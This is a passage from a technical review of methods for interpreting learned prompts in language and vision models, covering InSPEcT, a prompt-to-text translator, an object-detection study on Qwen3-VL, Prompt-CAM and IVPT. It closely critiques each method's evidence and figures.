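The second strategy translates the learned vectors into words after training, without changing the training itself. CLIP outputs only vectors, not text, so this work began with language models. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) present InSPEcT, a method that has the model that uses the prompt also describe it. InSPEcT runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes the learned prompt and InSPEcT saves the prompt's internal vectors at one layer. The second run uses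 a text that lists a few example tasks, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam, and ends with a row of x's. InSPEcT replaces the vectors of the x's with the saved ones at a chosen layer, and the model continues the text. If the model processes the prompt as a task description, it should continue with a description of that task.

This often worked with two Llama models on four text classification tasks. One correct description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Prompts with higher task accuracy also gave better descriptions. Ramati and colleagues left a fifth task, TREC, out of their results because its prompts had low accuracy and poor descriptions.

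Kongsomjit and colleagues found InSPEcT much less dependable. Most choices of the two layers gave nonsense, so they tried all 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs to find the one whose output best matched the known task. This search only works if you already know what the prompt does. On a new collection of classification tasks, even the best pair from the training tasks didn't recover a single class name. For a prompt that classifies sentences by musical instrument, InSPEcT produced "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", a fluent sentence that came almost word for word from one of Ramati and colleagues' example tasks rather than from the prompt.

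Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator instead. They generated 5,500 small datasets with five classes each, trained a prompt of 20 vectors on each one, and then fine-tuned a Llama model with LoRA to output the class names from those vectors. On datasets held out from training, the translator named 80% of the classes on average. For the instruments, it listed all five but wrongly added harp, cello and banjo. A second translator, for more varied language tasks, matched the official descriptions only loosely, with a word-overlap score of 0.238 out of 1. Used as ordinary prompts, the translated descriptions kept 32% of the original prompts' performance on average.

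In this training, the translator learns to output the official description of each task, because nobody has a true description of what each prompt does. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, which may be true of the prompt but incomplete. The omission could matter a great deal for a prompt like the résumé-ranking one that Khashabi and colleagues imagine. Training would reward the translator for writing "rank these applicants" even if the prompt also discriminated against some of them.

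### One to three vectors for object detection

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, from September 2026, applies this strategy to images. It uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. The task is object detection, so the model must name each object and give the coordinates of a box around it. The researchers used 20 datasets from specialised areas such as aerial photographs, industrial defects and medical scans, with ten labelled images per dataset.

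The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a true one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each class, average precision summarises what fraction of the predicted boxes are correct as the model finds more of the true objects. mAP averages this over all classes and over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, on a scale from 0 to 100.

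The learned prompt consists of one to three vectors of 4,096 numbers each, placed between the image and the question. Each vector starts as the embedding of a single space, so it hardly changes the question at first. The frozen model scored 10.8 when the question contained only the class names, and the learned vectors raised this to 14.2.

The best LoRA update matched the learned prompts' average score of 14.2, but it trained 174.6 million parameters, compared with an average of 7,168 for the prompts. The five other LoRA ranks scored between 12.1 and 13.7. Although the averages were equal, the best update scored much higher than the prompts on aerial images (20.2 against 9.0) and lower on sports (9.6 against 13.8). LoRA reached 14.8 with hand-written instructions added to the question, but the researchers didn't test learned prompts with those instructions.

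They also found that the best LoRA update lowered the model's accuracy on general questions about pictures by 35%. The learned prompt causes no such loss because one can leave it out of other questions. But one can also switch off a LoRA update that hasn't been merged into the weights, so the comparison is between an absent prompt and an active update. The 35% drop does show how much accuracy the model would lose on these questions if the update were merged.

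All the main results come from single training runs, and the prompts are sensitive to the random seed. When the researchers retrained them with two more seeds on eight datasets, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. They describe the spread as 20–28%. Their published scores on these datasets average 14.0 for the original seed and 9.8 and 10.2 for the new ones, compared with 10.0 for the frozen model. Much of the drop comes from one dataset, wb-prova. Without it, the three seeds beat the frozen model by 4.4, 1.8 and 1.4 points. LoRA varied less on six of the eight datasets and averaged 12.3 over its seeds, compared with 11.3 for the prompts. The tie at 14.2 may therefore be partly due to a lucky seed.

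### What the vectors are close to

The study first looked up each vector's nearest neighbours among Qwen3-VL's word vectors and its embeddings of image patches. When the question omitted the class name, the nearest patches showed the object to be detected, so the vectors seem to have replaced the missing name. When the question included the class name, the vectors did not match patches of the object. The nearest words stayed close to the starting point in both cases.

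The researchers conclude that with the class name present, the vectors act as general instructions for detection. This is plausible because naming the object twice would add little. But the lookup only shows that these vectors don't resemble the object. It gives no positive evidence that they are instructions, and it doesn't show what the instructions would be.

An appendix tests whether the neighbours can do the vectors' job. The researchers replaced each trained vector with its nearest word or patch and ran the model again on nine datasets, with these average scores:

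| What the model receives | mAP |
|---|---|
| No learned vectors | 8.9 |
| Trained vectors | 13.1 |
| Nearest words | 9.9 |
| Nearest patches | 5.3 |

Nearest words kept about 24% of the gain over all nine datasets, and about 33% on the six where they beat the frozen model. Nearest patches made the model worse on average and left it with no usable detections on three datasets. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's main text that the neighbours retain most of the adaptation. They are at most a partial exception to Patel and colleagues' finding that nearest words lose the whole gain. The appendix uses prompts trained with the class name in the question, so it doesn't test the case in which the patches looked meaningful.

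### Describing images with and without the vectors

When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL directly what the vectors mean, it usually answered with the nearest word, the space. The same problem was clearer in a small arithmetic experiment, where they trained ten vectors to make a smaller model add or multiply numbers without any instruction. When they asked this model about the vectors alone, it produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. When a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often named the right operation. Even then, its descriptions didn't track its ability. With the prompt for adding single digits, it answered correctly 96% of the time but often described the task as completing a sequence.

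For detection, the researchers therefore kept the vectors in their usual place and had the model describe images. The procedure has three steps:

1. With the vectors in place, the model describes the objects to be detected in every training image.
2. The model condenses these descriptions into one general instruction.
3. The researchers add the instruction to the ordinary question, remove the vectors, and measure mAP on the test images.

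The control was the same procedure without the vectors in step 1. It was needed because a capable model can write useful instructions just by looking at ten images, whatever the prompt contains. The averages below cover all 20 datasets and include GEPA and DetPO, two programs that search for good text prompts.

| What the frozen model receives | mAP |
|---|---|
| Class names only | 10.8 |
| Class names and hand-written instructions | 11.3 |
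| Prompt found by GEPA | 11.6 |
| Instruction written without the vectors (control) | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the vectors | 12.5 |
| Prompt found by DetPO | 12.5 |
| The vectors themselves | 14.7 |

(The last score is above 14.2 because the researchers chose the vectors' position for each dataset by its test results.)

The instruction written with the vectors scores 1.7 points higher than class names alone, but the control also scores 1.4 points higher. The remaining 0.3-point difference combines gains on 10 datasets (1.9 points on average) with losses on the other 10 (1.4 points on average). Even if every gain were exactly 1.9 and every loss exactly 1.4, the standard error of the average would be almost 0.4, which is larger than the difference. Variation between seeds adds more uncertainty, since a different run would produce different vectors to describe. The researchers treat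 differences below about one point on a single dataset as ties.

They point out that the gains were largest where the model is weak, at 4.1 points for aerial images and 2.6 for documents. With the vectors in place, the descriptions also mentioned finer details of the objects. Both could be real effects, but each of these categories contains only two datasets. The evidence shows that the procedure produces useful instructions, but not that they contain anything from the learned prompt.

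### What gets lost in translation

The researchers also gave the raw vectors and their text description to a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors scored higher on 18 of 20 datasets, averaging 11.6 to the description's 9.3, even though they were fitted to the older model and any language model can read the text. The description scored lower even with the researchers using the better of its two versions for each dataset.

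The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper also reports an average of 10.7 for the same vectors on the same model. Both figures are above the newer model's score of 9.9 with class names alone. The description scored below 9.9, so if the evaluations are comparable, the translated prompt made the newer model perform slightly worse.

The vectors therefore contain something that helps detection, works to some extent in both models, and is missing from the description. The control suggests that little of the vectors' content reached the text in the first place. On the original model, the vectors add 3.9 points to the score with class names alone, but only 0.3 points of the description's gain depend on the vectors, about 8% as much. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that language can carry less information than the vectors, though that may also be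 true. The written instruction that Zhang and colleagues tried in place of their learned prompt had failed in much the same way as the description.

### When a description is more than a good guess

A fluent description may not be faithful to the prompt, as InSPEcT's incorrect sentence about Shakespeare and Marlowe showed. Even a correct task description is weak evidence of faithfulness if the translator could have produced it from its examples, its training or the images. A description would be better evidence if it revealed something about the prompt that the task's official description leaves out, and the model's behaviour confirmed it.

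Ramati and colleagues come closest to this in an experiment with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words happen to occur often with one label, as "outside" does with "follows", and a model can exploit this without understanding the sentences. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts, saved them at several stages, and used InSPEcT to ask which features they rely on. These words became more common in the answers as soon as training began, while common words and random words became slightly rarer. When an answer mentioned one of the linked words, the model also tended to choose the associated label too often for sentence pairs containing it, but there was no such tendency on average when the answer didn't mention the word.

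This is better evidence than a correct task name, because nothing in the task's description mentions "outside". It is still a correlation, though, and training could have made both the words and the biased predictions more common without one reflecting the other. The reported p-value, about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, probably overstates the certainty, since the observations are repeated measurements of only ten prompts.

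Ramati and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a causal test in which one edits the description, turns it back into a learned prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Turning text back into an equivalent prompt is an unsolved problem, but an easier test is possible for object detection. If, according to the description, the vectors direct the model to a particular detail, such as the stitching on a ball, one could alter that detail in test images and compare the drop in mAP with and without the vectors. A larger drop with the vectors would support the description.

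## Prompt-CAM and prompts assigned to classes

Once a prompt has been trained, it's hard to confirm a description of what it does, so it may be easier to decide its purpose before training. *Prompt-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives a frozen vision transformer one learned prompt per class, so with 200 bird species, one prompt is for the cardinal and another is for the red-winged blackbird. The model predicts the class whose prompt has the highest score, and the explanation shows where in the photograph that prompt attended. The aim is to find traits, which are visible details, such as a red spot on a wing, that distinguish a species from similar-looking ones.

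### From prompts to class scores

Prompt-CAM is a small change to VPT-Deep. It ignores the class token at the end and scores the prompts' own outputs. For a backbone with 12 layers, the last step is

[x_12, Z, E_12] = L_12([x_11, P_11, E_11]),

where P_11 contains one prompt p_c for each class c, and Z contains the corresponding outputs z_c. The score for class c is

s_c = w · z_c,

where w is a single trained vector that all classes share. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training minimises −log p(correct class) by adjusting only the prompts and w.

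In VPT-Deep, only a prompt's key and value matter. In the last layer of Prompt-CAM, the prompt's query matters too, because the query determines which patches contribute to z_c. The prompts in the first eleven layers work as they do in VPT and aren't assigned to classes.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried inserting the class prompts earlier and passing them through the remaining layers. Accuracy fell and the attention maps became more diffuse as the prompts passed through more layers. The researchers explain that early features are too noisy to tell species apart, and that the same vectors then have to adapt the backbone as well as find traits.

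### Why training favours distinguishing traits

The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is p(c) − 1 for the correct class and p(c) for every other class. Training on an image therefore raises the score of its own class and lowers the others, most of all those with high p(c). If the blackbird's prompt attends to black feathers, the blackbird score also rises on pictures of cowbirds, and training on those pictures lowers it. A red wing spot is a better target because it rarely appears in pictures of other species.

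The shared vector w is supposed to ensure that this happens through attention. Take a simplified last layer with one head, in which a prompt's output is just the attention-weighted sum of the patches' values v_j. Then

s_c = Σ_j A_cj (w · v_j),

so a patch is worth the same amount, w · v_j, to every class, and classes can differ only in where they attend. Here is an invented example with four patches:

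| Patch | Worth (w · v) | Blackbird prompt's attention | Cowbird prompt's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing spot | 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Black head | 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Black belly | 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| **Score** | | **3.2** | **2.2** |

The blackbird class scores higher because its prompt attends to the red spot. If every patch had a value of 2, both classes would score 2 regardless of where their prompts attended. An ordinary classification head, however, has a separate weight vector w_c for each class, so if every patch vector encoded that the image shows a blackbird, the head could use that information even if the attention weights were meaningless.

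A real layer adds the prompt's own vector to what the prompt collects and sends the sum through a small network. If all the patches had the same value v, the score would be some function F(p_c + v), which can still vary between classes and between images. So the abstract goes too far in saying that the correct class's prompt "must" attend to patches that other classes' images lack. The design encourages the prompt to do this, but experiments have to show to what extent it does.

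The loss also doesn't restrict a prompt to the bird, so a prompt could come to depend on the background, as the imagined heron classifier depends on reeds.

### A red-winged blackbird, from image to explanation

Suppose the model has learned the 200 species of CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, and receives a picture of a red-winged blackbird. The first eleven layers turn the picture into 196 vectors, one per patch. In layer 12, the blackbird's prompt forms 12 queries, one per attention head, and each query gives an attention map over the patches. The blackbird's score is the highest of the 200, so the model predicts that species.

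Twelve maps are too many to read, and some don't matter. To rank them, Chowdhury and colleagues "blur" heads one at a time:

1. For each remaining head, replace the correct class's attention map with equal weights on all patches and recompute its score.
2. Permanently blur the head whose loss leaves the score highest, since the decision depended on it least.
3. Repeat until blurring any further head would change the prediction.

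In the invented example, equal weights would lower the blackbird's score to 2.0, below the cowbird's 2.2, so that head would have to stay.

For the actual blackbird, the top maps highlight the red patch on the wing. A person has to recognise this as "red wing patch", and Chowdhury and colleagues checked it against the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's field guide. When they edited the patch out of the photograph, the map no longer highlighted that spot, and the model predicted a bronzed cowbird.

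This is good evidence about one photograph, because the edit changed a specific detail and the prediction changed as expected from the map. A useful control would be editing something the map didn't highlight, such as the feet, and checking that the prediction stays the same.

One can also look at the attention map of a class the model did not predict. On pictures of a Baltimore oriole, the oriole's prompt attends to the orange belly and black wings, while the cowbird's prompt attends to the black wings and head. Comparing the maps of the correct and predicted classes makes some mistakes easier to understand.

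According to the supplement to *Prompt-CAM*, about four of the 12 heads are critical for most species in CUB. For the yellow-breasted chat, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply after eight heads had been blurred. Because blurring changes the predictions, the model must be using where its prompts attend. But a blurred head isn't necessarily irrelevant. If two heads both attend to the red patch, blurring either one does little harm, and the procedure will blur one of them.

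The heads don't have fixed meanings either, so someone has to interpret the maps again for each species. For example, head 6 is among the top two for both the chat and the red-faced cormorant, but it contributes to a map of the yellow underside for the chat and of the red head or neck for the cormorant.

### Accuracy compared with a plain classifier

Chowdhury and colleagues used 13 datasets: eight of animals, three of plants and fungi, and two of cars and food. Their frozen backbones were DINO and its successor DINOv2, both trained on unlabeled images, and BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on pictures of living things. The baseline was a linear classifier on DINO's features. The column for Prompt-CAM on DINO gives two figures, one from the January 2025 version of the paper and one from the conference supplement.

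| Dataset | Linear classifier, DINO | Prompt-CAM, DINO | Prompt-CAM, DINOv2 | Prompt-CAM, BioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 98.1% | 97.4% / 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| CUB (200 birds) | 78.6% | 71.9% / 73.2% | 74.1% | 84.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 82.4% | 77.0% / 81.1% | 81.3% | 73.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 92.4% | 87.6% / 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.2% |

The supplement's text still gives the older 71.9% for CUB, so it isn't clear which figure is final. Either way, Prompt-CAM is 5 to 7 points behind the linear classifier on CUB, although it trains far more parameters. It may trail ordinary VPT by more. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-Layer Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.1% for VPT-Deep on CUB with a DINOv2 backbone of the same size. Its experiments used images 518 pixels wide and a variant of DINOv2 with extra tokens, so the 15-point gap to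 Prompt-CAM's 74.1% isn't a controlled comparison.

Chowdhury and colleagues expected to lose accuracy because they wanted to stop the model from using shortcuts. They show photographs that only the linear classifier classified correctly, including a rose-breasted grosbeak whose red breast is barely visible and a distant, badly lit painted bunting. They believe the linear classifier recognised these birds by their overall shape or the background, while Prompt-CAM failed because the trait was missing.

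That would be a reasonable tradeoff for a tool meant to find traits, but a few selected photographs can't show that it explains the whole gap. CUB records which attributes each photograph shows, so one could compare the two models only on pictures where the species' main traits are visible. If the explanation is right, most of the gap should disappear.

### Do the maps show what drives the decision?

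To measure faithfulness, Chowdhury and colleagues used two standard scores. For the deletion score, one removes the most highlighted parts of the image first and tracks the probability of the class, which should fall quickly, so lower is better. For the insertion score, one starts without the image's content and adds the most highlighted parts first, so higher is better. On CUB with DINO, these were the results:

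| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-CAM | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The three other methods produce post hoc heat maps, and Chowdhury and colleagues applied them to the linear classifier. The comparison therefore changes the model as well as the map. A classifier that loses confidence when any part of the image is missing will get a good deletion score with almost any map. Running Grad-CAM on the Prompt-CAM model would separate the two effects, and so would scoring random maps on both models. The table shows that the highlighted regions matter to the Prompt-CAM model's predictions, but it gives little evidence of how much better Prompt-CAM's maps are than the others.

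Prompt-CAM's maps show exactly the attention that goes into the class score, whereas most of the attention in the maps Zeng and colleagues drew for visual prompts couldn't reach the classifier. The general doubt about attention still applies, since a map shows the attention weight A_cj but not how much the patch's content affects the score. The published definition also normalises each map over the patches alone, while the real layer divides attention among the other prompts too. With 200 prompts, 196 patches and a class token, equal scores would give the patches only 49% of the attention, and the map would look the same if they got 5%.

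As with SAE features, the evidence in a highlighted patch may also have come from elsewhere in the image.

### The human study

The supplement describes a study with 35 participants who knew nothing about the models. They saw the top maps or prototypes from each method, together with a list of the bird's traits from CUB, and ticked the traits that seemed highlighted. They ticked 60.49% of the traits for Prompt-CAM, compared with 39.14% for TesNet and 30.39% for ProtoConcepts, two prototype-based methods.

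The difference is large, but the study covered only four species (the cardinal, painted bunting, rose-breasted grosbeak and red-faced cormorant). All four have bright, well-defined markings, and the study used images that every method had classified correctly. More participants wouldn't make up for the small number of species. A group of gulls would be a harder test because, according to the supplement, a western gull shares many traits with its relatives and takes several subtle ones to identify.

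The score also doesn't penalise a map for highlighting too much. A map that covered the whole bird would highlight every trait on the list but wouldn't help a birdwatcher identify the species. And the study measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Fish families and lookalike birds

Biologists often identify a species by working down a tree of distinguishing features, from family to genus to species. Chowdhury and colleagues imitated this on Fish Vista, a dataset with 414 labels, by training separate prompts for different branches of the tree. The tail and pelvic fin were enough to identify a clownfish's family, and the pattern on its body and tail identified the genus. Separating *Amphiprion clarkii* from *Amphiprion melanopus* required the pelvic fin and the white stripes.

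Prompt-CAM describes this result as preliminary, and it shows a sensible progression on one example. The paper compares the traits the model identifies with attributes already recorded in the dataset, so a match means that the model rediscovered a known trait. It doesn't claim to have found any trait that was new to experts. Such a claim would require a trait missing from existing identification keys and a specialist to confirm it on specimens the model had never seen.

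Another variant compares two species by feeding in only their two prompts. Comparing a Brewer's blackbird with a similar dark species highlighted a difference in the eyes, which the model didn't need for less similar birds. This could help someone who keeps confusing two species. But the prompts in the last layer also attend to each other, so removing the other 198 changes the scores. The resulting map explains a choice between two species, and the model may have based its original choice among all 200 on something else.

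Imageomics, a research institute that supported the work, already uses the method for teaching. In its tutorial, *Prompt-CAM*, biologists compare maps for similar species and judge for themselves whether the highlighted regions match known field traits such as bill shape.

### Do the prompts themselves need a meaning?

Wang and colleagues object that Prompt-CAM's prompts are still unconstrained vectors. The prompts are not tied to an image region or to a concept shared by several classes, and prompts in different layers are not linked. To fix this, their own method builds prompts from image regions.

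The criticism describes the method accurately. We know which prompt vector belongs to the cardinal, but not what its 768 numbers mean. Most of the prompts don't even have a class. With 200 species and 12 layers, the standard design trains 2,400 prompts, and 2,200 of them are general-purpose prompts in the first eleven layers. These change the patch vectors that the class prompts later attend to, and the maps don't show how.

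The number of prompt parameters also grows with the number of classes. For CUB, the prompts have 12 × 200 × 768 = 1,843,200 trained parameters, about 2% of the backbone's size, and a task with 1,000 classes would need 9.2 million. Much of this growth is avoidable because only the last layer needs a prompt for every class.

Whether the missing meaning matters depends on what one wants to explain. Someone who asks why the model called this bird a red-winged blackbird can get a useful answer from the map, the blurred heads and the edited photograph, without interpreting the prompt's entries. Shared concepts wouldn't necessarily make that answer more faithful, and Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include Prompt-CAM, so there is no measurement of whether they would. Prompt-CAM is less helpful for finding which species have the same red wing patch, because it gives each species its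 own maps, and a person has to look through them and decide which ones show the same thing.

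## IVPT and prompts built from image regions

Interpretable Visual Prompt Tuning (IVPT), which Wang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses one set of concepts for all species. This would make it easier to find every species with a red wing patch. VPT uses the same prompts for every photograph, but IVPT computes its prompts from each photograph, starting from the average patch embedding in a region such as the wing.

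### Part-prototype networks

The idea of tying a learned vector to part of an image comes from part-prototype networks, of which ProtoPNet was the first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed it to classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs:

1. A convolutional network turns a 224-pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors z.
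2. For each prototype p, ProtoPNet computes the similarity log((‖z − p‖² + 1)/(‖z − p‖² + ε)) at all 49 positions, where ε is a tiny constant, and keeps the highest value.
3. A linear layer multiplies these values by weights and adds them up into one score per class.

Each class has its own ten prototypes, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. Near the end of training, ProtoPNet replaces every prototype with the closest patch vector from the training images of its class, so each prototype can be shown as the image patch it came from. One photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

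Chen and colleagues prefer these explanations to post hoc ones because the network uses the similarities to classify the image.

Wang and colleagues saw three gaps in earlier work on part-prototype networks. These networks link a concept to an image region but not to a prompt vector. They treat prototypes as isolated, so nothing connects a beak to the head it belongs to. And because each class has its own prototypes, the networks can't easily represent a feature that many species share. Sharing prototypes between classes wasn't new, though. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field's problems, lists it among the remedies for having too many prototypes.

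### From patches to a prompt

IVPT works in the last four layers of a vision transformer. Each of these layers has a set of prototypes q_1, …, q_m, which are trained vectors of the same length as the patch embeddings and serve all classes. IVPT builds the prompts for a layer in three steps:

1. **Match.** For each patch embedding e and each prototype k, compute a_k = exp(−‖e − q_k‖²) / Σ_l exp(−‖e − q_l‖²) + b_k, where b_k is a trained number that depends only on the patch's position.
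2. **Assign.** Give the patch to the prototype with the highest a_k. The patch keeps this value as its weight r_k and counts as zero for all other prototypes.
3. **Average.** Compute the prompt p_k = Σ r_k e / Σ r_k over all patches.

Here is an example with three patches, two prototypes, q_1 = (1, 0) and q_2 = (0, 1), and no position term:

| Patch | Squared distance to q_1 | Squared distance to q_2 | Weight for q_1 | Assigned to |
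|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | q_1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.77 | q_1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | q_2 |

The first prompt is (0.88 · (1, 0) + 0.77 · (0.8, 0.2)) / (0.88 + 0.77) ≈ (0.91, 0.09). Only one patch belongs to q_2, so the second prompt is (0, 1).

If the middle patch in another photograph is (0.6, 0.4) and the prototypes stay the same, the patch's weight for q_1 drops to 0.60 and the first prompt changes to about (0.84, 0.16).

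The position term b_k lets a prototype favour some part of the frame regardless of what the photograph shows there. This may help on a dataset where the bird is usually near the middle, but it also means a patch can be assigned to the "head" region partly because of its position.

### From regions to a class score

The four layers have 17, 14, 11 and 8 prototypes, including one for the background in each layer. Wang and colleagues intend the larger sets to pick out fine details and the smaller ones broader parts. To connect the sets, a trained layer sorts each layer's prompts into four groups or the background. IVPT averages the prompts in each group, normalises the result and passes it through a small trained network. The transformer receives these four "fused" prompts instead of the original region averages. For example, the prompts for a beak, a crown and a throat might become one prompt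 for the head.

After the last layer, IVPT uses four prototypes to divide the photograph into coarse regions. The classification head scores each region's vector separately, and the score for a class is the average of the four. Suppose the four regions' scores for "cactus wren" are 6, 2, 1 and −1. The average is 2, of which the first region contributes 6/4 = 1.5.

This is the most useful part of the design, because readers can see exactly how much each region added to the score. *Tell me why* (2025) proposes reporting how much of a prediction the displayed prototypes explain. In IVPT, they explain all of it, as long as the display includes all four regions. In ProtoPNet, all 2,000 similarities can affect a class score, so a display of only the top few is incomplete. Wang and colleagues' examples include a cactus wren for which one concept had an importance score of 0.43, and a Forster's tern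 for which another concept scored highest, at 0.37.

IVPT also trains parts of the backbone, including the class token, the position embeddings and, in DINOv2, the register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. Wang and colleagues count 106,850 parameters in the prototypes and position terms, about 0.12% of ViT-Base. That count excludes the sorting layers, the small networks after them and the classification head. A single 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, so the excluded parts could easily have more parameters than the counted ones.

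### What the losses reward

Training minimises the sum of three losses with equal weight:

L = L_cls + L_ps + L_con.

L_cls is the usual cross-entropy for classification. L_con is the concept region consistency loss, which is small when the fine regions in a group, taken together, cover the same patches as the matching coarse region. L_ps is the part-shaping loss, which Wang and colleagues took from earlier research on finding object parts without labels. It rewards regions that

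- have vectors pointing in different directions,
- move with the image when one shifts, rotates or rescales it,
- appear in at least some images of each batch,
- claim their patches clearly, without near-ties, and
- form connected areas.

A further term requires some background in every image and favours positions near the edges. It multiplies the background's weight at each position by a number that is 0 at the centre of the image, 0.5 at the middle of each side and 1 in the corners.

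This is a sensible description of how bird parts usually appear in a photograph. But it also means that the model is trained to produce tidy, connected region maps, so they are weak evidence about how it recognises birds. The same problem affects a test of the connection between layers. Wang and colleagues found that the grouped fine regions overlap with the coarse ones by between 98.7% and 99.2%, but L_con trains the model to produce this overlap. The result shows that the training succeeded, but two regions can cover the same patches without representing related concepts.

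### The consistency and stability scores

Researchers used to support claims about prototypes with a few well-chosen pictures. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) replaced the pictures with two scores. Both scores use CUB's labels, which mark the locations of 15 body parts, such as the back, breast and legs, in its photographs.

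For each test image, Huang and colleagues draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where a prototype is most active, and note which body parts are inside. A prototype is consistent if the same part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test images of its class, or 24 images out of 30. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent.

The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the box still contains exactly the same parts after noise is added to the image and the box is redrawn, averaged over all prototypes.

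ProtoPNet scored only 15.1% to 31.6% for consistency on five backbones, so most of its prototypes didn't stay on one body part even within a single species.

The consistency and stability scores should be read together because each can be misleading on its own. The box covers about a tenth of a 224-pixel image, and a bird's beak, eyes and throat are close together, so a prototype can land on different parts of the head and still count as consistent. A prototype that always lands on the same branch has no body part in its box before or after the noise, so the formula counts it as perfectly stable.

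### Results on birds

Wang and colleagues computed both scores on CUB, using ten of IVPT's concepts. These are the results with DINOv2-B, the version of DINOv2 that is the same size as ViT-Base:

| Method | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 27.6% | 57.0% | 85.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 68.6% | 71.4% | 89.9% |
| VPT-Shallow | 12.7% | 40.3% | 88.5% |
| VPT-Deep | 14.6% | 39.5% | 89.1% |
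| VPT-Deep with prototypes | 70.2% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| IVPT | 75.3% | 75.9% | 90.8% |

IVPT has the best figures in every column, and its prompts are readable without a loss of accuracy. The low scores for VPT are harder to interpret because a VPT prompt has no region of its own. Its score depends on which region the evaluator assigns to it, and nothing in VPT's training encourages the prompt to follow a body part.

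The most informative row is VPT-Deep with prototypes, a variant in which Wang and colleagues added their prototypes only after the last layer, for the final classification. This alone raised consistency by 55.6 points, over nine-tenths of the difference between VPT-Deep and IVPT. The score rose because it was now measured on the prototypes. The change did not explain VPT-Deep's own prompts, which are still free vectors inserted in the earlier layers.

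On the smaller DINOv2-S, IVPT had lower consistency than Huang and colleagues' network (63.5% versus 65.7%), though its stability and accuracy were still higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models have too little capacity. But size alone can't be the reason, because IVPT beat the same network by 8.4 points on DeiT-S, a small ViT trained in a different way.

To see which parts of the design matter, they added them one at a time on DINOv2-B:

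| Version | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the last layer only, using attention over the whole image | 62.7% | 64.3% | 88.4% |
| Averaging within regions added | 65.4% | 68.3% | 89.8% |
| Prototypes in several layers added | 70.4% | 70.9% | 90.5% |
| Fusion of fine prompts into coarse ones added | 75.3% | 75.9% | 90.8% |

Averaging within regions accounts for more than half of the gain in accuracy, while the last two steps account for most of the gain in consistency.

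The evidence for reducing the number of prototypes from layer to layer is weaker. With ten prototypes in each of the four layers, consistency was 75.6%, slightly higher than with a decreasing number, although stability fell to 71.2%. Extending IVPT to a fifth layer lowered consistency to 66.6%. Wang and colleagues think that shallower layers contain fewer concepts that people would recognise. If so, this limits how far IVPT can be extended, and its explanations will not cover what happens in the first eight layers of the backbone.

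The IVPT paper also shows region maps for bird species left out of training and for crowded scenes. On the new species, the prototypes still located heads and wings. In crowded scenes they sometimes failed, and a prototype for bird legs often responded to a branch whose texture resembled the scales on a leg.

### The study with 20 people

Agreement with annotated body parts doesn't guarantee that people understand the regions, so Wang and colleagues also ran a study with 20 participants. In one stage, participants described 100 regions from CUB photographs in their own words. Wang and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy "in matching human descriptions to prototype intentions".

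It's hard to know what this figure means. IVPT finds its prototypes without labels, so they have no predefined meanings. Somebody must have named them first, presumably by looking at the regions they pick out, but Wang and colleagues don't explain who did this or who judged whether a description matched. If the reference names came from the same kind of pictures as the descriptions, the study shows only that people agree on what a highlighted region, such as a wing, depicts.

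Participants also rated the progression from shallow to deep layers on a five-point scale. The averages were 4.7 for preserving detail, 4.8 for forming meaningful larger concepts and 4.8 for a natural transition. For a red-winged blackbird, they noted a progression from the curve of the wing's edge to the shape of the shoulder patch.

These ratings are very high, but the study included no baseline, such as VPT-Deep with prototypes or a bird divided by hand into nested parts. The hand-divided bird might also score close to 5, even though no model produced it. The study is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it can't show whether they accurately explain the model.

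### Does IVPT explain visual prompts?

IVPT doesn't explain the prompts that VPT learns. Anyone who wants to use it on a trained VPT model has to replace the model's fifty prompt vectors with region averages and train again. IVPT is therefore an interpretable alternative to VPT, which may well be worth having.

The new prompts may also work differently. The limits that Petrov and colleagues derived for prompting depend on each prompt contributing a constant vector. An IVPT prompt carries information about the particular bird, so those limits don't apply in the same form. This could explain some of the gain in accuracy, regardless of whether people can read the prompts.

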